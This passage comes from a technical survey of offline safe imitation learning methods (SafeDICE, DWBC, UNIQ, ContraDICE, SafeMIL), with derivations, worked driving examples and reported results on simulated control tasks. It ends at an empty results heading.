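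To compare DWBC with SafeDICE, Jang and colleagues reversed the labels. The discriminator now looks for unsafe steps, $\eta$ is the unsafe share, and each unlabelled step gets the weight $1-D$. Leaving aside the extra $\log\pi$ input, the loss for one pair is

$$-\eta\rho_N\log D-(\rho_U-\eta\rho_N)\log(1-D),$$

and the best output is $D=\eta\rho_N/\rho_U$. The weight is then $(\rho_U-\eta\rho_N)/\rho_U$, which is SafeDICE's $e^{r_\alpha}$ up to a constant factor if $\eta=\alpha$. With perfect classifiers and the right share, the two methods would clone the same steps equally.

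They differ in how they handle an unknown share. If the user sets $\eta$ too high, $\rho_U-\eta\rho_N$ is negative for some pairs and the loss has no minimum, as in MixGAIL's gradient-based variant. This probably explains why Jang and colleagues found DWBC very sensitive to $\eta$, with policies that sometimes stopped doing the task. Finding a good $\eta$ also requires testing policies in the environment.

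### Choosing the unsafe share

SafeDICE takes the largest share that never makes the subtraction negative:

$$\hat\alpha=\min_{(s,a)}\frac{\rho_U(s,a)}{\rho_N(s,a)}=\min_{(s,a)}\frac{1-D(s,a)}{D(s,a)}.$$

Both cases below use an environment with three state-action pairs and a true unsafe share of 0.3. Safe demonstrators never use the third pair in the first case and use it 10% of the time in the second.

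| | Safe | Unsafe | Unlabelled | Unlabelled ÷ unsafe | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, pair 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Case 1, pair 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 1.23 | 0.4 |
| Case 1, pair 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Case 2, pair 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Case 2, pair 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Case 2, pair 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.417 | 0 |

In the first case, every unlabelled visit to the third pair comes from an unsafe run, so the smallest ratio is exactly 0.3 and the recovered distribution is correct. In the second case, some of those visits come from safe runs, so the estimate rises to 0.417 and the subtraction removes the third pair completely.

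That may remove useful behaviour. Suppose the third pair is hard braking. Reckless drivers brake hard often because they keep getting into dangerous situations, while careful drivers do it occasionally for good reason. A policy cloned with these weights would hardly learn to brake hard. The code subtracts a further 0.00001 from $\hat\alpha$ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, but the pair's reward is still about −10.

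The size of the error depends on $m$, the smallest value of $\rho_P/\rho_N$ over all pairs. Jang and colleagues state that the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the true and recovered distributions is at most $m/(1+m)$. In the second case, $m=0.1/0.6=0.167$, so the bound is 0.143, and the actual error is 0.1.

The bound isn't correct in general, because the proof contains a sign error. The estimate satisfies $1-\hat\alpha=(1-\alpha)(1-m)$, but the proof uses $1+m$ in place of $1-m$. With the sign corrected, the recovered distribution is

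$$\hat\rho_P=\frac{\rho_P-m\,\rho_N}{1-m},$$

and its error is $\tfrac{m}{1-m}$ times the total variation distance between $\rho_P$ and $\rho_N$. For two pairs with safe frequencies (0.8, 0.2) and unsafe frequencies (0, 1), the error is 0.2, above the published bound of 0.167. The error never exceeds $m$, however, so the main conclusion holds. If unsafe drivers often do something that safe drivers almost never do, the subtraction is nearly exact.

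By the corrected formula, the error also makes the recovered behaviour more cautious. Its expected cost is $(J_P-mJ_N)/(1-m)$, where $J_P$ and $J_N$ are the costs of the safe and unsafe runs, and this is below $J_P$ whenever the unsafe runs cost more. In the 70/30 pool, unsafe steps make up 1% of the safe runs and 6% of the unsafe ones. If the classifier can distinguish only these two kinds of step, $m$ is one sixth and the recovered cost is $(10-60/6)/(5/6)=0$. SafeDICE would then try to remove every unsafe step, including the 700 in the runs that count as safe.

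More data could not correct the estimate in the second case, because the unlabelled frequencies fit an unsafe share of 0.3 with safe behaviour (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a share of 0.417 with safe behaviour (0.7, 0.3, 0) equally well. Ivanov (2019), in *DEDPUL*, explains that positive and unlabelled data determine only an upper limit on the share. That limit is the ratio SafeDICE uses. Researchers usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming that some region contains only the labelled class, as the third pair does in the first case.

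### A minimum over noisy ratios

All of this assumes exact ratios. A program has to take the smallest of the classifier's estimates over the whole unlabelled set, which will be the one with the largest downward error. If 1,000 pairs have a true ratio of 0.3 and each estimate has an independent random error of about 10%, the smallest estimate will typically be around 0.2. Ivanov raised this concern about the same 2008 estimator, and experiments confirmed that the estimator can systematically underestimate the share.

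Underestimating the share makes the policy less safe, because part of the unsafe behaviour stays in the target. With a true share of 0.3 and an estimate of 0.2, the remaining unsafe share is $(0.3-0.2)/(1-0.2)=12.5\%$. If the pool's safe and unsafe runs follow separate routes, with costs of 10 and 60, the expected cost is 16.25, which is over the limit of 15. Perfect ratios would have given 10. Staying within the limit requires an estimate of at least about 0.22.

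The classifier can also err in the other direction. Regularisation pulls its outputs towards one half, which pulls the ratios towards 1. For example, a true ratio of 0.3 corresponds to an output of 0.77. If regularisation lowered that output to 0.70, the estimated ratio would rise to 0.43. SafeDICE regularises its discriminator with a gradient penalty, so this error may partly offset the first bias.

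Overfitting is a worse problem, because a large network could memorise ten labelled trajectories and output less than one half for every unlabelled step. The estimated share would then exceed 1, and the reward formula would require the logarithm of a negative number. A discriminator trained on a small labelled set and a much larger supplementary set also tends to learn a biased boundary, according to *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026).

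If there is a purely unsafe region, at least one estimator of the share converges at a rate of $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller sample (*Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, 2020). For SafeDICE, the smaller sample is the labelled unsafe set, so collecting more unlabelled driving would not help much. The steps within a trajectory also resemble each other, so ten trajectories contain less information than thousands of independent steps would.

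Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, avoid relying on a single pair. Applied to this problem, their method would count the steps in each set that the classifier scores above a threshold. If 20% of the labelled unsafe steps and 6% of the unlabelled steps are above it, the estimated share is $0.06/0.20=0.3$. Errors on individual steps largely average out. The method picks the threshold with the lowest upper confidence bound, so that it does not select a ratio that is low only by chance because it is based on a handful of steps. The method is still used outside robotics, for example in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026).

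SafeDICE could use this estimate, but it would lose the smallest ratio's guarantee that the logarithm in $r_\alpha$ exists for every unlabelled pair. With a higher share, the program would have to clip negative values inside the logarithm. Jang and colleagues did this when they tried fixed shares between 0 and 0.8 on the walking task. Setting the share automatically from the smallest ratio gave the best results, so the errors in the minimum were either small on that task or partly cancelled out.

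### Results on five simulated tasks

Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on three tasks from the Real-World RL (RWRL) suite, a set of simulated control problems with safety constraints, and on two Safety Gym tasks with a simple point robot. For each task, they trained one policy that took the cost into account and one that ignored it. The unlabelled set contained runs from both, and the labelled set contained runs only from the second. (The description of the Safety Gym data says that the labelled runs came from the cost-aware policy, but this contradicts the paper's own definitions and cost figures.)

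The unsafe demonstrators' average costs were 317, 378 and 324 on the RWRL tasks, and 108 and 166 on the Safety Gym tasks. The table gives the normalised return and average cost of each learned policy over five training runs. COptiDICE is an offline constrained method that received the true reward and cost of every step.

| Task | Unlabelled / unsafe runs | Safe demonstrators' cost | Cloning: return / cost | DWBC: return / cost | SafeDICE: return / cost | COptiDICE: return / cost |
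|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5,000 / 80 | 72 | 100 / 184 | 100 / 190 | 100 / 155 | 108 / 98 |
| Walker | 2,000 / 10 | 56 | 98 / 152 | 99 / 106 | 100 / 69 | 98 / 78 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 / 50 | 97 | 100 / 178 | 100 / 167 | 100 / 148 | 87 / 130 |
| Goal | 2,000 / 50 | 14 | 94 / 51 | 94 / 48 | 92 / 39 | 93 / 49 |
| Button | 2,000 / 50 | 12 | 89 / 98 | 86 / 96 | 71 / 71 | 94 / 111 |

SafeDICE had a lower average cost than cloning and DWBC on every task. It also beat two other baselines, one that learned a reward by ranking unlabelled runs above unsafe ones and one that cloned the unlabelled data while making the unsafe actions less likely. DWBC and the last baseline had an advantage, because Jang and colleagues tried eight settings for each and kept the best. SafeDICE lost much return only on Button, where the safe demonstrators got less than half the return of the unsafe ones.

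SafeDICE did best on the walking task, Walker. With ten labelled trajectories, none of its runs there violated the constraint, compared with 22% under cloning. On the other four tasks, 21% to 34% of SafeDICE's runs still violated it. SafeDICE closed 87% of the gap between cloning's cost and the safe demonstrators' cost on Walker, but only 26% to 37% on the other tasks.

In theory, the learned policy should be at least as safe as the safe demonstrators, because any error in the exact method makes it more cautious. In all five tasks it was less safe. Underestimating the share of unsafe behaviour in the unlabelled data could cause this, as could mistakes in the final cloning step, and the published results aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

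SafeDICE also did not improve the worst runs on Cartpole, where the worst 10% had an average cost of 404, compared with 393 for cloning. Jang and colleagues explain that some starting positions make a violation unavoidable. That can explain only part of the result, because COptiDICE reduced the same average to 184 and violated the constraint in only 6% of runs.

In further tests on Walker, Jang and colleagues reduced the labelled set from 50 trajectories to 20, 10 and 5, and SafeDICE's lead over the baselines grew. SafeDICE also stayed ahead when they changed the unlabelled set from 250 safe and 1,000 unsafe trajectories to 1,000 safe and 250 unsafe. This supports choosing $\alpha$ automatically, since a fixed value would have suited only some of these mixtures.

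### Unsafe behaviour that the labels miss

In these experiments, the labelled and unlabelled unsafe runs came from the same policy. Real accident records may match the dangerous driving in an ordinary log less closely. Suppose 70% of the trips in a log are safe, 20% run red lights and 10% follow too closely, while the labelled set is split evenly between the two violations. The ratios of each violation's share in the log to its share in the labelled set are $0.2/0.5=0.4$ for red-light running and $0.1/0.5=0.2$ for close following, so SafeDICE subtracts a share of 0.2, the smaller ratio. This removes all the close following but only half the red-light running, which still makes up 12.5% of the target. If the labelled set contained only close following, red-light running would make up 22% of the target, slightly more than in the original log.

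Jang and colleagues tested such a mismatch in a small grid world with two kinds of unsafe route, and found that SafeDICE avoided both. The calculation above implies that some of the under-represented kind should remain, but a small share would be hard to see in their diagrams, which shade each arrow by the probability of the move. Larger tests suggest that the problem is serious. Seo and colleagues found that SafeDICE broke the cost limit on 20 of 38 tasks, and they attribute this to an unsafe set that covered too little of the unsafe behaviour.

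## UNIQ and its 2025 successor: training away from undesirable behaviour

SafeDICE subtracts an estimated unsafe share from the unlabelled data and imitates the remainder, so a poor estimate leaves unsafe behaviour in the target. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) uses the same two sets of data but instead trains a policy whose occupancy measure is as far as possible from that of the undesirable demonstrations. The final version of this work appears to be *No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025). ContraDICE, from the same group, adds a few expert demonstrations, so the policy is also trained towards expert behaviour. Both UNIQ and ContraDICE are fully offline.

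### Inverse Q-learning

Both methods build on IQ-Learn, an imitation method from 2021 that needs only one function where GAIL needs a discriminator and a policy. This is the Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward that the policy expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$, including a bonus for acting randomly later on. The rest follows from it:

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a|s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)},\qquad r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

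$V$ is the value of a state, and the policy favours actions with a high $Q$. The reward is $Q$ minus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose that at a red light $Q$ is 2 for braking and 0 for driving on. Then $V=\log(e^2+1)\approx2.13$, and the car brakes 88% of the time. If braking leads to a state with a value of 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the reward for braking is $2-0.9\times1=1.1$.

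Every reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function, so IQ-Learn can search over Q-functions alone. It looks for one that gives the expert's steps a high reward while keeping the policy's total value low. It does not need GAIL's alternating game, because the formula for $\pi$ gives the best policy for the current reward.

### Reversing the objective

UNIQ turns this around. With $\rho_N$ for the undesirable distribution, it solves

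$$\min_\pi\min_r\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_N}[r(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r(s,a)]-H(\pi)+\psi(r),$$

where $\psi$ is a penalty on extreme rewards. The reward function lowers this objective by giving undesirable steps a low reward and the learner's steps a high one. The policy lowers it by collecting more reward. Both reduce the same objective, so the problem is cooperative, as in SIM.

For a given $Q$, the policy's expected reward plus its entropy equals its value at the start of a run. The problem therefore reduces to

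$$\min_Q\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_N}[r_Q(s,a)]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s)]+\psi(r_Q),$$

where $r_Q$ is the reward computed from $Q$. Something is lost in the reversal. IQ-Learn's problem has a single optimum, but UNIQ's is neither convex nor concave in $Q$, because $V$ is convex and now enters with a minus sign. Training can therefore stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

The penalty $\psi$ matters because the two players would otherwise raise the stakes for ever. Hoang and colleagues use a quadratic penalty. They print it as $t-t^2$, which curves the wrong way for a minimisation and would itself send the objective to minus infinity. With the plain penalty $\mathbb{E}_{\rho_U}[r^2]$, averaged over the unlabelled data, the best reward for a fixed policy is

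$$r(s,a)=\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_N(s,a)}{2\,\rho_U(s,a)}.$$

If the safe and unsafe runs in the 70/30 pool follow separate routes, and choosing a route counts as a single step, a policy that copies the pool gets a reward of $0.7/1.4=0.5$ on the safe route and $(0.3-1)/0.6=-1.17$ on the unsafe one. Once the policy always takes the safe route, the rewards are 0.71 and −1.67, so the reward signal grows as the policy improves.

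Substituting this reward back shows that the policy is maximising its entropy plus the distance

$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_N(s,a)\big)^2}{4\,\rho_U(s,a)}.$$

Unlike the KL divergence that Jang and colleagues rejected, this distance stays finite when the policy takes a step that never occurs in the unsafe runs, provided the unlabelled data contain that step. It doesn't measure usefulness, though. If the safe runs in the pool split into a common route (60% of all runs) and a rare one (10%), a policy that always takes the rare route gets a distance of 3.33, while one that always takes the common route gets 1.25. A policy can therefore score well by doing something unusual and pointless, and only the later cloning step discourages this.

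### What the unlabelled data contribute

A few labelled trajectories are not enough to train a Q-function. UNIQ therefore computes the first term of its objective from unlabelled steps, weighting each step by the density ratio $\rho_N/\rho_U$. Hoang and colleagues train two classifiers to estimate this ratio, but at the optimum the second classifier's output is 1 minus the first's, so the single discriminator in SafeDICE would give the same ratio.

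The policy then comes from weighted behavioural cloning on the unlabelled set, with weights $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$. Extracting the policy directly from $Q$ would be simpler, but offline Q-functions tend to overestimate the value of actions that the data don't contain. In the experiments, direct extraction made the results fluctuate much more.

The density ratio makes only the first term independent of the quality of the unlabelled data, although Hoang and colleagues state that it does so for the outcome as a whole. The penalty and the cloning step also use unlabelled samples, and cloning multiplies each action's weight by how often the action occurs. Their proof that cloning recovers the policy from $Q$ leaves out this frequency. For the cloned policy to take the unsafe route 10% of the time, safe steps need 9 times the weight of unsafe steps if safe and unsafe runs are equally common, and 144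 times the weight if there are 16 unsafe runs for each safe one.

### Results for UNIQ

Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ on Safety Gym's goal and button tasks, with both the point robot and the car. The unsafe runs came from a policy trained without constraints, and the safe runs came from SIM. The unlabelled set always held 1,600 unsafe runs, with 1,600, 400 or 100 safe ones. The table gives return and cost for the mixtures with 1,600 and 100 safe runs. Its last column shows the results of cloning the safe runs alone, which requires labels.

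| Task | Safe : unsafe runs | Cost limit | Cloning all: return / cost | SafeDICE: return / cost | UNIQ: return / cost | Cloning safe runs: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 1 : 1 | 25 | 26.8 / 42.7 | 26.6 / 36.3 | 20.7 / 23.5 | 25.9 / 26.0 |
| Point, goal | 1 : 16 | 25 | 27.1 / 51.0 | 27.1 / 50.7 | 26.4 / 40.6 | 25.9 / 26.0 |
| Car, goal | 1 : 1 | 25 | 32.0 / 43.4 | 29.8 / 36.4 | 21.0 / 15.4 | 26.2 / 23.6 |
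| Car, goal | 1 : 16 | 25 | 35.2 / 56.2 | 35.1 / 55.5 | 34.3 / 53.1 | 26.2 / 23.6 |
| Point, button | 1 : 1 | 25 | 25.9 / 92.9 | 23.0 / 66.5 | 8.8 / 12.2 | 16.4 / 29.1 |
| Point, button | 1 : 16 | 25 | 30.6 / 130.9 | 30.3 / 128.6 | 14.9 / 55.5 | 16.4 / 29.1 |
| Car, button | 1 : 1 | 50 | 14.1 / 132.3 | 11.8 / 116.2 | 2.3 / 35.9 | 4.4 / 56.7 |
| Car, button | 1 : 16 | 50 | 24.8 / 223.7 | 24.7 / 232.5 | 14.0 / 144.0 | 4.4 / 56.7 |

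UNIQ had the lowest average cost of the six methods in all twelve settings. It met the cost limit in five settings, while the other methods, which included DWBC and one that learns from pairwise preferences, never met it. UNIQ's cost rose steeply when safe runs were scarce. On the car's goal task, it rose until it was close to that of plain cloning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that UNIQ doesn't depend on the unlabelled data.

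UNIQ's gains in safety also came with much lower returns. Hoang and colleagues attribute the low returns on the button tasks to a lack of high-return options once the policy avoids undesirable actions. This can't be the whole reason, because the safe demonstrators averaged 15.6 on the point robot's button task. UNIQ earned only 8.8, even though half of its unlabelled data came from those demonstrators. We would expect low returns from a policy trained mainly to differ from undesirable demonstrations.

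SafeDICE barely improved on cloning at the 1:16 mixture. An error in the estimated share of unsafe demonstrations probably explains much of that. If we count all 1,600 runs from the unconstrained policy as unsafe, the true share is 94%, and an estimate of 80% would leave 71% of the target unsafe.

UNIQ's best results came from two tasks in which the simulated robots Cheetah and Ant must keep below a speed limit. With one labelled trajectory, UNIQ's average cost was 0 for Cheetah and 17 for Ant, while SafeDICE's was 576 and 507. UNIQ's returns were close to those of the safe demonstrators. Speeding is probably an easy case, because the unsafe demonstrators broke the limit at more than 600 steps per run, so most of the labelled run given to the classifier was unsafe. On the goal tasks, violations make up a much smaller part of an unsafe run.

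When Hoang and colleagues raised the number of labelled trajectories from 25 to 500 on the two goal tasks, costs generally fell for every method. UNIQ's cost fell most, eventually below that of cloning only safe runs. Removing the unlabelled set made the results erratic, since the learner then had no examples of what it should do.

### ContraDICE: adding expert demonstrations

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, give the learner a small expert set too. *DualCOIL*, a 2026 conference paper with a nearly identical abstract, appears to be the published version under a new name. ContraDICE solves

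$$\min_\pi\;\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_E)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_N),$$

where $\alpha$ is now the weight on avoiding the undesirable set. Apart from scaling, this is the objective for which the SIM experiments found two discriminators so unstable. ContraDICE solves it without an adversary, and that depends on the objective being convex.

The proof takes a few lines. Write $d$ for the policy's distribution and expand both divergences:

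$$\mathrm{KL}(d\|\rho_E)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(d\|\rho_N)=(1-\alpha)\sum_{s,a} d\log d\;-\;\sum_{s,a} d\,\big(\log\rho_E-\alpha\log\rho_N\big).$$

The second sum is linear in $d$, so it doesn't affect convexity. The function $d\log d$ has second derivative $1/d$, which is positive, so the whole objective is convex if $\alpha$ is at most 1. The flow constraints are linear, so Lagrangian duality applies as it does in SafeDICE. Other divergences don't split this way. With them, the objective's curvature depends on the data and can turn negative wherever the expert never goes.

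At $\alpha=1$ the first sum vanishes, leaving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $\log(\rho_E/\rho_N)$. When $\alpha>1$ the objective is concave, so its minima lie at corners of the set of valid occupancy measures, which correspond to deterministic policies. A descent method may end at a corner that is not the global minimum. The DICE derivation also fails, because the point where the derivative is zero is now a maximum.

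### Moving past the expert

The effect of $\alpha$ is easiest to see without flow constraints. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$d(s,a)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_N(s,a)^{\alpha}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose there are two actions, which the expert takes with frequencies (0.6, 0.4) and the undesirable demonstrator with frequencies (0.2, 0.8). For $\alpha=0.5$ the formula becomes $\rho_E^2/\rho_N$, which gives $0.36/0.2=1.8$ and $0.16/0.8=0.2$. Normalizing these values gives the solution (0.9, 0.1), so the policy takes the second action 10% of the time, compared with 40% for the expert.

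| $\alpha$ | Share of the first action | Share of the second action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 99.95% | 0.05% |

At $\alpha=1.5$ the true minimum is to take the first action every time, but the formula returns 0.7%, which is the worst possible choice.

Moving the policy past the expert, away from unsafe behaviour, helps if the expert is slightly unsafe. If the safe runs from the 70/30 pool serve as the expert set and a classifier can distinguish steps only by whether they are safe, setting $\alpha=0.5$ lowers the share of unsafe steps from 1% to 0.16%.

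The same calculation is harmful if careful drivers also need the second action, as with the hard braking that SafeDICE can remove. ContraDICE cannot distinguish actions that are common in bad runs because they cause trouble from those that are common because they respond to it. Islam makes a related objection to avoiding failed trajectories uniformly, because much of a failed run may be correct up to one local mistake. His method, CHALIDE, tries to find where the run departs from a good strategy and trains the policy away from the behaviour only there. In robot navigation, *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses collisions only to lower the estimated value of dangerous states and actions, while the policy learns its actions only from successful runs.

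### From the objective to a policy

ContraDICE trains in three stages.

1. **Two classifiers.** One separates expert data from the union of the expert and unlabelled sets, and the other separates undesirable data from that union. With $\rho_U$ now standing for the union, their density ratios give each stored step the score
$$\Psi=\log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_U}-\alpha\log\frac{\rho_N}{\rho_U}.$$
2. **A Q-function.** The program lowers the policy's total value while raising the reward $r_Q$ on stored steps, each weighted by $e^{\Psi/(1-\alpha)}$. A quadratic penalty keeps the rewards from growing without limit.
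3. **A policy.** The last stage is cloning on the union, with weights $e^{Q/\beta}$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favour high-value actions.

The exact dual problem contains the exponential of $(\Psi-r_Q)/(1-\alpha)$, which can become very large. Hoang and colleagues replace it with its tangent line at $r_Q=0$. With this substitution, the second stage weights the union by $e^{\Psi/(1-\alpha)}$. The weighted union is, up to a constant factor, the solution of the problem without flow constraints, so ContraDICE is in effect IQ-Learn with that solution as its expert. In the two-action example, it would imitate (0.9, 0.1). The line is a poor approximation when rewards are far from zero, but it worked better in practice than the original exponential. Clipping the exponential prevented numerical failures, but performance dropped and the policy failed to learn on some tasks.

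In the published pseudocode, the classifiers take only the next state as input, although in the theory scores are defined for state-action pairs. Two actions that lead to the same next state would therefore get the same score, even if one was more violent than the other.

The cloning weights also differ from UNIQ's, which subtract $V$. The subtraction rescales the weights of all actions in a state equally, so it makes no difference to a policy that can represent any function. A neural network with limited capacity fits states with high weights more closely, so the subtraction changes what it learns. Leaving $V$ out removed one source of error and made training more stable.

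### Results for ContraDICE

Hoang and colleagues built 18 datasets from nine simulated tasks, covering walking and running robots, a robot hand and a kitchen. Each included one expert trajectory, 10 or 25 undesirable ones, and an unlabelled set that mixed a large low-quality dataset with a few expert runs. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert behaviour. ReCOIL, ILID and SMODICE are earlier methods that learn from expert and unlabelled data.

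| Method | Labelled data it received | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the unlabelled set | None | 26.4 |
| Cloning the expert trajectory | Expert | 2.9 |
| SMODICE | Expert | 21.2 |
| ILID | Expert | 32.4 |
| ReCOIL | Expert | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE with $\alpha=0$ | Expert | 78.8 |
| SafeDICE | Undesirable | 19.5 |
| DWBC, adapted | Both | 9.2 |
| ContraDICE | Both | 94.1 |

ContraDICE scored highest on 17 of the 18 datasets. Using the undesirable data added an average of 15 points over its own version at $\alpha=0$, which ignores that data. The gain was much larger on some tasks. On one task in which the hand moves an object, the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1, while on one of the Ant datasets it rose from 102.4 to 107.4.

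The other two rows with undesirable data are weak evidence. SafeDICE was trained without the expert trajectory, and its unlabelled sets were mostly bad runs. The adapted DWBC divides by the difference between two discriminators' outputs, which can be zero or negative, so the adaptation alone may have caused its failure.

None of these experiments measured safety. The "undesirable" runs came from random or half-trained policies and, for some of the hand tasks, from people. They were labelled undesirable because they scored lower than the expert, not because they broke a safety limit. The results show that ContraDICE can use bad examples to improve task performance. Runs that are fast and successful but dangerous are harder to distinguish from expert behaviour, and UNIQ's costs on the goal tasks suggest how much harder this is.

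### How much undesirable data, and how much weight

With one expert trajectory, ten undesirable ones were enough for ContraDICE to reach its best score on all eight locomotion and hand tasks in this test, and even one helped. Without undesirable data, it needed three to five expert trajectories to reach its peak. Hoang and colleagues estimate from this that two to five undesirable trajectories help about as much as one expert trajectory. That ratio probably holds only for tasks like these, where bad runs differ from good ones at nearly every step.

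ContraDICE's advantage can disappear when good data are plentiful. On the locomotion tasks, ILID overtook ContraDICE with $\alpha=0$ when the expert set was large enough. ILID discards transitions that don't connect to expert behaviour, whereas ContraDICE clones from the whole union dataset and sometimes gives a poor step a high weight.

Varying $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9 had a noticeable effect, but a broad range of values worked. For the main results, Hoang and colleagues chose a value between 0.2 and 0.8 for each dataset, using 0.4 or 0.6 for 14 of the 18. They also tried values of 1 and above with a modified objective that does not divide by $1-\alpha$, but this generally performed poorly.

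The constant $\beta$ is more of a problem. In Hoang and colleagues' results, scores on Hopper, a one-legged robot, depended heavily on $\beta$, although they conclude that it needs little tuning. With random runs in the unlabelled set, the score was 7.9 at $\beta=10$, 67.4 at $\beta=20$ and 94.4 at $\beta=30$. The best setting also varied between tasks, from 3 to 30. As with DWBC's $\eta$, finding a good value requires testing policies in the environment, and a reasonable guess made without those tests could have left the Hopper robot hardly moving.

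## SafeMIL and OSIL: finding the unsafe steps in a trajectory

An accident report marks a whole trip as unsafe, but the danger may have lasted for only 20 of its 1,000 steps. SafeDICE, UNIQ and ContraDICE all train classifiers on single steps and give each step the label of its trajectory, so the other 980 steps would be wrongly labeled unsafe.

With plenty of data, much of this error cancels out, as it does in SIM, because ordinary steps are about as common in both sets. But with only ten labelled trajectories, chance differences between the sets can mislead the classifier. For example, if most of those trajectories took place at night, the classifier can lower its loss by treating night driving as unsafe.

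Burnwal and colleagues developed two offline methods that learn a cost for each step by comparing groups of steps. SafeMIL appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, and OSIL followed at the AAMAS conference in May. Like SafeDICE, both start from a few unsafe trajectories and a large unlabelled set, with no recorded rewards or costs.

### Bags of trajectories

SafeMIL takes its name from multiple-instance learning, a kind of classification in which only groups of examples have labels. Each group is a "bag" and its members are "instances". A bag is positive if at least one instance is positive, and negative otherwise. The learner has to work out from the bag labels which instances are positive.

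Burnwal and colleagues use whole trajectories as the instances, although the definition above seems to fit a single trajectory directly, with steps as the instances and "unsafe" as the positive class. In their setup, a bag is positive if it contains at least one safe trajectory, so a bag drawn from the labelled unsafe set is negative. A bag drawn from the unlabelled set is positive with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the safe share of that set and $K$ is the number of trajectories in the bag. Even if only 5% of the unlabelled trajectories are safe, a bag of 128 contains at least one of them 99.9% of the time.

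A neural network $\hat c(s,a)$, with outputs between 0 and 1, supplies the learned cost of each step. The score of a bag $B$ is the average discounted cost of its trajectories,

$$\mathrm{Score}(B)=\frac1K\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t).$$

In each round of training, the program draws a bag $B_N$ from the unsafe set and a bag $B_U$ from the unlabelled set, then adjusts $\hat c$ to reduce

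$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{Score}(B_N)}}{e^{\mathrm{Score}(B_N)}+e^{\mathrm{Score}(B_U)}}.$$

The fraction is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn two scores into the probability that one ranks above the other. Training pushes the unsafe bag's score above the unlabelled bag's.

Because the score is an average, it does not follow the "at least one" rule. A single safe trajectory hardly changes the score of a bag of 128. Burnwal and colleagues prove that the unsafe bag scores higher with the probability given above, but they assume that all unsafe trajectories have similar costs. If unsafe runs instead had an average cost of 60 with a standard deviation of 20, and 5% of the unlabelled runs were safe with a cost of 10, the unsafe bag would have the higher true cost in only about 83% of comparisons, not 99.9%. Training can tolerate some wrong comparisons, but a varied unsafe set makes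 the signal noisier than the theorem implies.

### What the cost network learns

The loss never mentions single steps, so it is not obvious why the cost should end up on the dangerous ones. The reason is that steps equally common in both sets add the same amount to both scores. With large bags, and labelled unsafe runs that are typical of the unsafe runs in the unlabelled set, the difference between the scores approaches

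$$\sum_{s,a}(\rho_N-\rho_U)\,\hat c=p\sum_{s,a}(\rho_N-\rho_P)\,\hat c,$$

where $\rho_N$, $\rho_U$ and $\rho_P$ are the occupancy measures of the unsafe, unlabelled and safe runs. To make this as large as possible, the network should output 1 wherever unsafe runs go more often than safe ones, and 0 everywhere else. The safe share $p$ only changes the scale, so SafeMIL avoids SafeDICE's problem of estimating how much of the unlabelled set is unsafe.

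If the only distinction the network can make between steps in the 70/30 pool is safe versus unsafe, it recovers the true cost exactly. However, the size of the difference doesn't matter under this rule, so an action that is slightly more common in unsafe runs gets the same cost as a collision. A real network is probably less extreme, but larger bags bring it closer to this rule.

Processing full trajectories takes a lot of computation, so in practice the bags hold segments of 5 or 10 steps. Many segments from the unsafe set are harmless. If the danger lasts for 20 consecutive steps out of 1,000, a random five-step segment includes some of it about 2.4% of the time. A bag of 128 segments then has about three such segments on average, and about 4% of bags have none. Averaging over many segments keeps most comparisons between bags correct.

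### From costs to copied trajectories

SafeMIL trains its policy by weighted behavioural cloning on the unlabelled set. Every step in a trajectory $\tau$ gets the same weight,

$$w(\tau)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac1\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

With the published setting of $\beta=0.5$, a trajectory whose learned cost is 1 higher than another's gets about one seventh of the other's weight, and one whose cost is 5 higher gets about 1/22,000. This is close to keeping only the safest trajectories. SafeMIL estimates a cost for each step but uses it to judge whole trajectories, so it wastes most of the safe steps in unsafe runs.

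Burnwal and colleagues also tried weighting each step separately by $1-\hat c(s,a)$, which did slightly better on one task and slightly worse on another. Haroon and Fleming got much worse results with step weights, even with exact costs, so two tasks are not enough to settle which approach is safer.

The discount factor causes another problem. At $\gamma=0.99$, a step halfway through a 1,000-step trajectory counts for less than 1% as much as the first step. If the program applies the formula as written to full trajectories, a crash in the second half would barely change the trajectory's weight.

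### SafeMIL's results

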